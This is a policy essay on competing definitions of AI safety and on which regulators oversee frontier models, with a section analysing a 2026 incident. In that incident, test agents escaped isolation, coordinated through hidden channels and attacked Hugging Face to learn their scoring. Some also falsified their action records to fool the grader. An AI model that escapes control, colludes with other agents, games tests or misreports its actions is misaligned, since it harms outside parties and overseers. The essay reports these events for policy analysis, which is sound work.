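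The letters are an important difference from the FSB's exercise, because a select committee can write to a company by name and publish the reply without waiting for the company to decide that a consultation concerns it. The MPs' recommendations on stress tests and critical suppliers address the financial system as a whole, which received less attention in the FSB's questions about individual firms.

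The vocabulary of frontier safety also appeared in consultation responses. TRAIS (2025), an academic submission, listed safety fine-tuning (further training to make a model behave acceptably), alignment with human values and internal red teaming as critical safeguards. But the topic was trust, specifically the risk that customers and financial firms might refuse to use AI. A lab would use the same three techniques to stop a model from helping with a weapon, so the word "alignment" in a consultation response is poor evidence that the respondent is worried about catastrophe.

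### What the labs asked for themselves

The labs have been much more forthcoming when governments asked about AI in general. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on AI accountability in 2023, OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Google preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system in which a central technical agency would support the existing sector regulators. The companies disagreed over whether safety should be the responsibility of a new body that examined models or of the existing regulators that examined how models were used.

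The White House asked a much broader question in February 2025, when it requested ideas for an AI Action Plan. It suggested about 20 topics, including chips, energy, copyright, national security and risk, and received more than 10,000 comments. Because respondents could largely choose their subjects, their submissions show their priorities better than answers to a questionnaire would.

Anthropic predicted that extremely capable AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked the government to build its capacity to test models for national security risks, tighten controls on chip exports and improve security at the labs. OpenAI had supported licensing two years earlier but now proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. It also asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Both companies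 wanted much more energy for data centres.

Google, which also wanted federal law to override differing state rules, argued that the companies deploying a model are often best placed to understand the risks of its use and to monitor it. This is true of matters such as how a bank treats applicants it refuses. But banks told the FSB that they couldn't get the information they needed to manage those risks. If a lab leaves the harms in a particular field to its customers and also withholds its test results from them, in practice no one will take responsibility for some of those harms.

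The final Action Plan, published in July 2025, assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, much as Anthropic had wanted. It also directed CAISI's parent agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The government thus kept part of the labs' definition of safety and dropped some of the wider definition. Neither decision can be credited to a particular submission, because there were 10,000 comments on the record and the new administration already had strong views.

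The British government's 2023 white paper consultation was general too, but more structured. The government asked whether measuring the computing power used to train a model could help govern foundation models. This concerns the model before anyone uses it, and neither the MHRA nor the FSB later asked anything similar. The government's February 2024 response included annexes listing the respondents and summarising the answers to each question, and a separate section on foundation models. The government still left sector regulators to apply the five principles, although their mandates did not cover most of what that section discussed.

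### The national academies

Learned societies also write reports on subjects they choose themselves, and these are a better guide to their views than consultation responses. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, approaches AI safety mainly through the reliability and proper use of science. In *Science in the age of AI* (2024), it worried that researchers might be unable to reproduce results from opaque models and might come to depend on the companies that own the best computers. It wanted scientists to assess the ethical risks of AI in their own fields, and suggested classifying the risks in sensitive subjects such as chemistry and biology.

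Those are two of the labs' main risk areas, but where a lab asks what an outsider could do with its model, the Royal Society asked what scientists owe the public when they use such tools. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, it also brought together 40 postgraduate students to test whether a language model's safeguards would prevent it from producing disinformation about climate change and COVID-19. The exercise applied red teaming, a method the labs use, to a harm that most labs do not track in their frameworks.

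As part of the government's preparations for that summit, the Royal Society held an event on AI safety risks across scientific disciplines, and the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences, held one on AI for the public good. Their contributions are hard to find in the Bletchley declaration's work programme, which concentrated on frontier risk. The declaration's references to fairness, privacy and bias are closer to what the British Academy's members study, but many other groups were also asking for those.

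The two academies had more visible influence earlier. Their joint report *Data management and use* (2017) argued that promoting human flourishing should guide how society governs data, and called for a body to oversee the whole field. The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation later that year. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, then set up the Ada Lovelace Institute with both academies among its partners. Others had been calling for similar bodies, so the report was one influence among several. It covered data and its social consequences, not machines escaping human control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the report helped to inspire, has since become one of the main critics of narrow definitions of AI safety.

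The Royal Academy of Engineering comes closest to the nuclear and aviation tradition. University of York researchers wrote the framework *Safer Complex Systems* (2020) for a programme the Academy runs with the Lloyd's Register Foundation. They included John McDermid, who later co-wrote *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. The framework is about failures that arise from the way parts of a system interact, even when each part works as intended. A bank run caused by obedient AI agents would fit this description well. The framework covers causes and controls in government and management as well as in the technology. It can deal with disasters, but it does not treat a model's abilities as a separate source of danger.

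The academy also has a role in professional standards. It publishes a statement of ethical principles with the Engineering Council, which keeps Britain's register of professional engineers. Under these principles, engineers should put the health and safety of others first, including when they work on AI. But registration is voluntary, and many people who build AI models have never applied, so the principle probably has less influence at a frontier lab than at a nuclear site.

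In the United States, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine addressed catastrophic risk directly in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published in March 2025. The report followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for a study of how AI could increase biological risks. It concluded that existing tools could help design simple biological structures such as toxins but could not design a new virus. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses can't infect people, and the researchers started from a well-studied natural virus, so the report was not simply wrong, but its conclusion had become a much less reliable guide to the future. Academies are good at weighing evidence carefully, but the evidence may change before they finish.

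### Doctors and psychologists

The medical bodies define safety mostly in terms of the patient. The US National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) lists safety as one of ten principles, along with others such as effectiveness, equity and accountability. It uses "safe" to mean continuous vigilance for harmful consequences to individuals and groups. Its commitments include monitoring performance and improving the wellbeing of the health workforce. The code is for everyone who develops or uses AI in health, so it could apply to a lab's health product, but it is voluntary and no regulator has to enforce it. It does not set limits for pathogens or loss of control, even though the academy belongs to the same institution that studied AI and biological weapons. The institution has produced two meanings of safety because it addressed care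 and biosecurity as separate questions.

Britain's medical royal colleges set training standards for specialists. Their joint body, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, put patient safety first in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2019), a report for NHS Digital, and wanted clinicians to work closely with the people who build AI tools. The Royal College of Radiologists has published more detailed practical guidance for imaging departments on choosing, introducing and monitoring AI. Such guidance isn't law, but it can influence what hospitals buy and what counts as good practice when a patient complains.

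The colleges' responses to the MHRA are consistent with this. The agency quoted one unnamed college as saying that "speed of implementation cannot be prioritised over safety". In the Commission's discussions with professional bodies, participants agreed that AI should support clinical judgement and not replace it. This position protects patients from unreliable software, but it also protects the professionals' own status and jobs. The public deliberations and surveys are useful evidence because people with no such interest also wanted human oversight. They were more relaxed about administrative uses, so their answers don't support keeping a clinician involved in everything.

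The American Psychological Association (APA) counts emotional dependence and deception as safety problems. In a November 2025 health advisory, it told people not to rely on general chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment, and called for protection against unhealthy attachment, with special safeguards for children. An earlier advisory that year dealt with AI and adolescents. Both advisories address effects on users and do not cover catastrophic risk. They cover much of what the labs began to measure only after ChatGPT had given users flattering responses and families had sued.

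The American Psychological Association (APA) took an unusually direct route to a regulator. In early 2025 it urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate chatbots that present themselves as therapists. Psychologists compete with these products for patients, so the APA's members had a commercial interest in the complaint, but it fitted the FTC's existing mandate, which covers companies that mislead their customers. In September the FTC used its general legal power to question companies about their business, and ordered seven of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. Lawsuits and press reports about teenagers had increased the pressure by then, so the APA deserves only part of the credit.

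## Frontier model failures that fall in no sector

The FTC could question chatbot companies in 2025 because consumers were already using their products. In July 2026, agents running mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell broke into another company's computers. The break-in harmed no patients, borrowers or passengers, so no sector regulator had an obvious reason to investigate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

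In a large OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents had to break into target programs by exploiting one specified flaw in each. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what went wrong. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test, each supposed to work in isolation. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was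 scoring them. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined in because they thought it would help the other agents.

About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a prototype "not intended for release". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but its cyber safeguards were switched off for the test.

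The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face contacted it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. The damage was tiny compared with what the labs define as severe harm. But hundreds of agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked another company without the developer's knowledge, and the labs describe loss of control as one of the main routes to catastrophe.

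### Who had authority to act

If the agents had taken patients' records or stopped a bank's payments, a health or financial regulator could have intervened, though mainly to question the hospital or bank about its defences. Hugging Face is a software platform and has no sector regulator.

Criminal law did not fit the break-in well. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar requirement, so a British prosecutor would have faced the same difficulty if the break-in had happened there.

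The federal government's voluntary testing scheme did not cover the prototype either, because it applies shortly before a model's first release and OpenAI never planned to release this one. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for damages, but the companies could settle privately without the public learning the cause.

That left officials who enforce laws covering the whole economy, above all US state attorneys general. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states also told OpenAI to halt the tests behind the break-in until it could run them safely (MLex, 2026). On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had broken the state's consumer protection laws. California opened its own investigation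 and served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

Subpoenas mattered because the only outside investigation had depended on OpenAI's permission. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their account, though they said it had removed little important to their conclusions. They could not question the research model, and they agreed not to assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material because there was so much of it, and they could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it.

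They also praised OpenAI for inviting them back twice and sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their work is the best public account of how the agents behaved. Nobody asked them whether the company was careless, so their work can't settle that question.

### California's two legal theories

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under two old and very general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, such as polluting a river.

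To prove a fraudulent practice, California Attorney General Bonta must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any customer relied on them. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The gap proves deception only if OpenAI had given people reason to think that the public list was complete or that the problem was rarer than it was.

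To prove public nuisance, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. He argues that the experiments endanger everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. A judge may find this too broad, since the known victims are particular organisations and the danger to everyone else has mostly not materialised. The advantage of a nuisance claim is that a court can order a company to remove a continuing danger before it does more damage.

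Both theories are stronger if OpenAI should have seen the attack coming, and Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports him on the early warnings. OpenAI has also acknowledged that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. This is good evidence that OpenAI should have known its containment was weak, but weaker evidence that anyone should have expected hundreds of agents to attack another company.

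OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. The problem is common. Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder. But this defence leaves open whether OpenAI described its own controls accurately, and escapes are easier to foresee when they are common.

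The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each of a million misled customers were one violation, the total would be $5 billion. The fines could matter less than the orders Bonta has also requested, which would take away any profits from the alleged violations and require OpenAI to change how it works.

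The complaint uses the labs' meaning of safety in a consumer protection case. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". But he dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and attributes the attack to a company testing dangerous products in a badly secured place. This argument is shrewd because a judge can decide whether OpenAI took proper precautions without deciding whether a model has aims of its own.

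### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC has taken a similar route but has got less far, with an investigation that could end without any charge. In late September it confirmed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since that summer. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* quotes no theory of the case from the agency, which confirmed only that it was looking for possible consumer protection violations.

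The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

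Deception is the easier claim to make against a lab, which may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials. If a company tells customers that it constantly monitors its agents, and the agents spend days attacking somebody without the company noticing, investigators can compare that claim with what happened. They don't need a capability threshold or a theory of catastrophe to do so. They can also examine statements about models that nobody outside the company has used.

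But a deception claim depends on a mismatch between what a lab said and what it did, so a lab can avoid one by promising less. A company that ran equally dangerous tests without ever saying anything reassuring about them would be harder to sue. This is a poor incentive, because much of what outsiders know about frontier safety comes from what the labs choose to publish.

An unfairness claim doesn't have that weakness, but the injury fits it less easily. OpenAI's customers seem to have lost nothing in the break-in, which the company said did not affect customer data or its services. The injury fell on Hugging Face and its users, who could not have avoided it. OpenAI could argue that the tests help it discover dangerous abilities before release, a benefit the FTC would have to weigh against the damage. That argument would be stronger if OpenAI had contained the tests properly.

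Consumer law fits much better when a product hurts the person using it. Boone counts at least eight states that had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. In one case, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured people ChatGPT was safe when it encouraged self-harm and violence. Florida can identify a product, a user and an injury, though it still has to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm.

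Even a successful FTC case might do little at first. The agency usually cannot fine a company for its first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Instead, it obtains an order setting out what the company must do, and can seek large penalties if the company later disobeys. Such an order could set detailed safety rules for one lab, but only after an accident, and the rules would not bind its competitors.

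### Laws written for frontier models

Legislators have tried to fill the gap with laws that regulate the models themselves. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Illinois has since adopted a law with the same threshold as California's, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

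| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those as capable as the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations, with the strictest duties for developers with revenue of at least $500 million | Essentially the same as California |
| Harm covered | Large-scale effects on the EU market, health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control | Same as California |
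| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Same framework and model reports; incident reports within 72 hours; a statement of who owns the company |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
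| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European definition is the widest because it includes fundamental rights, so on paper a model that spread discrimination across the EU could pose a systemic risk. In practice, most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they are complying with the law. Maldonado notes that the code narrows systemic risk to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are close to Google DeepMind's own list, so the code largely returns the European definition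 to the one the labs use.

New York made a more unusual choice by giving oversight to its financial regulator. The statute places the new office "within the New York department of financial services" and has it report to the head of the department, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The original bill would have given the attorney general access to companies' full safety plans, but the final version moved oversight to the financial regulator, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The governor signed that version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write its own rules. Large developers will pay a share of its costs, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the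 NY Raise Act*. The attorney general can still enforce some of the duties, as Davis Polk points out.

A banking and insurance regulator will therefore receive reports about bioweapons and escaped models, because the RAISE Act gives it a second definition of harm, separate from financial law. The department already examines companies, bills them for the examinations and enforces cybersecurity rules on financial firms. Judging whether a lab has properly tested a model for deception takes different skills, and New York will compete with the labs to hire people who have them.

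The size thresholds could also soon cover many ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer can also copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one that falls below the threshold. New York's first version covered such copies, but the final version does not. The European Commission can update its figure without a new law, whereas California requires only a yearly review.

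### Whether these laws cover the break-in

The break-in exposes a different weakness in each law. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the Act probably did not cover OpenAI's research model, which ran about 95% of the agents involved. The Commission could ask about GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI sells it in the EU, but Sol ran only about 5% of the agents.

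California's SB 53 covers unreleased models, and it also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. The law was already in force in July, but it was written for much larger disasters. Under both American laws, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

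A company must also report a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These cases were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was always about fooling the test's automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that the agents were cheating on a test, not trying to evade its monitoring. An official could answer that the scorer was one of the company's controls, and that agents able to falsify their records for one purpose could do it for another. I find no clear answer in the wording, so a lab could lose control of hundreds of agents and reasonably argue that it did not have to tell anyone.

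The laws Bonta chose to sue under are consistent with this. The title page of his complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, not SB 53. He can still use breaches of other statutes, potentially including SB 53, to prove that a business practice was unlawful.

### A new regulator or wider mandates

Supporters of a dedicated frontier regulator can use the break-in as their main example. The danger arose inside a lab, from a model with no customers, so a regulator that acts only once a product reaches a hospital or bank would have been too late. A dedicated regulator could inspect test environments, demand records, compare incidents between labs and decide for itself what to investigate. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Aviation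 authorities learn from near misses in much the same way.

The same body could share what it learned with sector regulators and run the tests that Bailey wants before models reach the financial system.

One argument against a new AI regulator is that it would have perhaps half a dozen important labs to oversee. It would recruit from them, depend on their technical explanations and lose staff back to them, so the industry could easily shape its thinking. It would also take years to set up, whereas existing bodies already have investigators, subpoena powers and courts that understand their laws. California sued about four months after the attack. A new regulator would also face political resistance, since the White House asked Congress in March not to create a new AI rulemaking body and British ministers still prefer sector regulators.

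Extending existing mandates also has drawbacks. OpenAI has faced overlapping demands from California, Alabama, a coalition of states and the FTC, which all rely on general laws and have no duty to understand frontier models. A lab could spend a great deal on lawyers without becoming any safer. Legal powers also don't guarantee quick answers. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

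Maldonado would reserve frontier laws for models with exceptional capabilities and leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws about how people use AI. That division makes sense for rules, because a biased loan decision and an escaped agent need different remedies. It works less well for sharing information, because a hospital, a bank and the frontier regulator may all need to know about the same fault in a model.

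New York has compromised by putting a specialist office inside an established regulator. This saves time and gives the office a parent agency experienced in enforcement, though the state may find it hard to supervise companies based mostly in California. The office's powers and staff will matter more than its location. Its most useful early reform would be to require companies to report a serious loss of control even when nobody is hurt, which may need an amendment to the Act as well as new rules.

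## Does a broad definition draw attention away from catastrophic risk?

New York's financial regulator will soon oversee frontier models as well as banks and insurers. Some people who worry about catastrophe object to handling such different problems together, or even calling them by the same name. They fear dilution, in which catastrophic risk loses attention, money or authority because "AI safety" now also covers biased loans and faulty medical summaries. Their opponents reply that the term was broad to begin with, or that a broad meaning protects more people.

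### The argument over the name

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, reports both sides of the dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for more than a decade that AI could wipe out humanity, wanted "different names" for preventing that outcome and for making sure that banks' AI makes fair loans. He argued that people usually do better when they think about different problems differently. A bank can find bias by comparing its refusals across groups of applicants and then correct the model, but nobody can study extinction that way.

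Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long focused on existential risk. He thought people should say exactly what worried them, so that someone concerned about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. He guessed that "safety" already covered almost as much as it ever would and that people would soon start using other words.

Other people in the article raised the political worry. Unnamed members of the industry feared that "safety" would lose its meaning and power as it came to include disputes over bias and diversity. Someone who attended a meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, thought conservatives might come to regard the whole subject as "woke AI". Work on bioweapon risks, which had not been a partisan issue, would then suffer along with content moderation.

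Albergotti sided with the critics, comparing AI safety to the work of the US workplace safety agency, which would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. This is a good argument against giving one agency every job, but a broad definition of safety doesn't require that. British aviation and nuclear inspectors, for example, both work on "safety" without doing each other's work.

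Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on bias were trying to broaden every term for work on preventing extinction in order to kill that work. Some critics certainly wanted less talk of extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, disputes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". But openly opposing a subject, as the editors did, is different from taking over its name. Not everyone who worried about present harms wanted the name, either. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, observed that even Kamala Harris's wide-ranging London speech tied policymaking to "safe AI", and the essay's title presents that as a lure.

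Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Semafor that the critics had the history backwards. In Nelson's account, academics and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had always worked with a broad definition, the UK had tried to narrow it in 2023, and Harris had reaffirmed it. Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had already argued for a broad approach in a July 2023 article in *Science*. In the abstract, reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, they call for a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying the people and institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself. They also point out that companies were cutting the teams that dealt with current harms while reportedly investing heavily in AI safety.

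Both sides oversimplify the history of the term. Most researchers on bias once described their work by other names, so the term was not always broad, but the *Blueprint* used "safe" in the broad sense a year before the Bletchley summit. Nelson also overstated how narrow the British institute was in 2023, when its plans still included bias. Who used the term first does not show which meaning works better now.

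### The case for counting every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be best, setting aside the term's history. They defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. They contrast it with the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause. They think many researchers would endorse the first if asked but act as if they believed the second.

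They judge a definition by whether it explains why typical work in the field belongs together and whether it helps to reduce harm.

On the first standard, they argue that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A researcher who learns how to filter such text has made progress on both problems, and it would be odd to count progress on only one as safety. The definition still excludes work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on justice for people an AI system has already harmed, unless the aim is to reduce future harm.

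For the second standard, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine different versions of the research community. In one, funders and governments choose projects and experts by how much harm of any kind they are likely to prevent. In another, they consider only future catastrophes. The second community rules out some useful projects and people, so it will probably prevent less harm. It also requires anyone who studies today's models to argue that the results will apply to future ones. Researchers who already believe in catastrophic risk will make that argument, while others with equally good experiments may not bother and so remain outside the field. A third version, which accepts only the methods of safety engineering, fails in a similar way because it excludes philosophical and political work on AI.

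They conclude that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic ones should publish in the same places, that labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should support good work that never mentions catastrophe.

A broad definition of AI safety could draw support away from research on catastrophic risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this research would lose only its automatic priority, and that funders would still choose it if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case they think giving it priority was a mistake.

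The reply assumes that funders can judge both kinds of work equally well. Suppose one project would almost certainly prevent 100 deaths from medical errors, and another has a small chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 10 million people. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the second project prevents 1,000 deaths on average, ten times as many as the first. If it is 1 in a million, the second project prevents only 10, a tenth as many. A funding panel cannot determine from data which figure is right, so it will be tempted to choose the project it can evaluate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that research on existing systems has the advantage of being easier to assess. A panel could therefore come to favour work on present harms without ever deciding that catastrophe matters less.

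One solution is to set aside part of the budget for catastrophic risk, though this would sometimes mean funding weak projects. Their argument therefore supports sharing a name, conferences and expertise more convincingly than it supports sharing a budget. Their argument also concerns a research field, whose members can change their priorities. A medicines regulator can't move its staff to pathogen research, even if somebody shows that this would save more lives.

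### Whose interests a narrow definition serves

Another objection to the narrow definition is that it suits the labs. An opinion piece in The Wire Science argues that companies give up much less by warning about a hypothetical threat than by dealing with harm their products already cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a related charge of "safety-washing". They argue that if safety concerns only future catastrophes, a developer can talk about it constantly while resisting rules that would work now.

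*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks claims about distraction into parts. For talk of extinction to distract people by feeding hype and investment, for example, hype and investment must have grown, the talk must have caused the growth, and the growth must have drawn attention from present harms. The second condition is doubtful because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the growing fear. The paper accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from current harms. But it finds that companies express a lot of concern about immediate harms in their public statements, at least about those that could damage their brands.

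The labs come closest to an answer when they explain that their safety frameworks give priority to the worst risks and that separate policies cover other harms. This is a reasonable response to the complaint that they ignore everyday harm, but it doesn't address the complaint about their interests.

The labs' requests to governments are better evidence, and they are mixed. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, which would have been an expensive distraction, but two years later it was asking for voluntary arrangements instead. Warning about catastrophe can also backfire on a company, since lawmakers have based frontier laws on the labs' own frameworks.

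A narrow definition helps the labs more clearly when its threshold is high. Almost everything that has gone wrong at a lab, including the break-in at Hugging Face, is far smaller than what California's frontier law defines as a catastrophe. Legislators set that threshold, but labs benefit from it whether or not they asked for it.

### How to recognise dilution

People who complain of dilution rarely specify what catastrophic risk has lost. It could be a clear term, public attention, money and staff, or legal authority, and losing one does not imply losing the others. As with claims of distraction, the complaint holds only if catastrophic risk has lost something, the broad definition caused the loss, and no other explanation fits better.

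| What catastrophic risk might lose | Evidence for dilution | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear word | Governments cut work on catastrophe because they associate "safety" with other causes | People use more precise terms, and the work continues |
| Public attention | People who hear about bias or job losses become less worried about catastrophe | Their worry about catastrophe stays the same or grows |
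| Money and staff | A funder moves money or people from frontier testing to other harms and gives the wider meaning of safety as a reason | Frontier budgets grow, or shrink for unrelated reasons |
| Legal authority | A government drops frontier rules because it has sector regulators | The same government has both |

### A clear word

The term "AI safety" did become less precise. Wang points out that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used "safety" for matters ranging from civil rights and disruption at work to biosecurity and foreign companies' training of models. A reader who sees only the word "safety" can no longer tell which of these a government means.

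The political backlash that the committee attendee predicted also came. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, but the changes that year mostly affected work on social harms. Both institutes kept their work on hacking and weapons, and the British one, now called the AI Security Institute, also kept its work on loss of control. It has since described its remit as "clearer, more focused".

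Loss of control may be an exception in the United States, because the renamed institute's list of tasks omits it. The commerce secretary's complaint about censorship suggests that resentment of the broad definition may have played a part, so the omission is possible evidence of dilution. But it has another good explanation, which is that the administration preferred risks it could demonstrate, and in mid-2025 hacking was much easier to demonstrate than an escaped model.

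Aguirre's prediction about adjectives has held up well. Companies publish "frontier" safety frameworks, the White House refers to "covered frontier models", and California and New York define "catastrophic risk" by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage. Legislators who want to regulate catastrophic risk no longer need "AI safety" to refer only to that risk. Terms such as "alignment" still cause some confusion, but writers can fix this by defining them, which is a much smaller burden than losing an institute.

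### Public attention

The best experiments on attention tested the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reports three survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited all participants from the online panel Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

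The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

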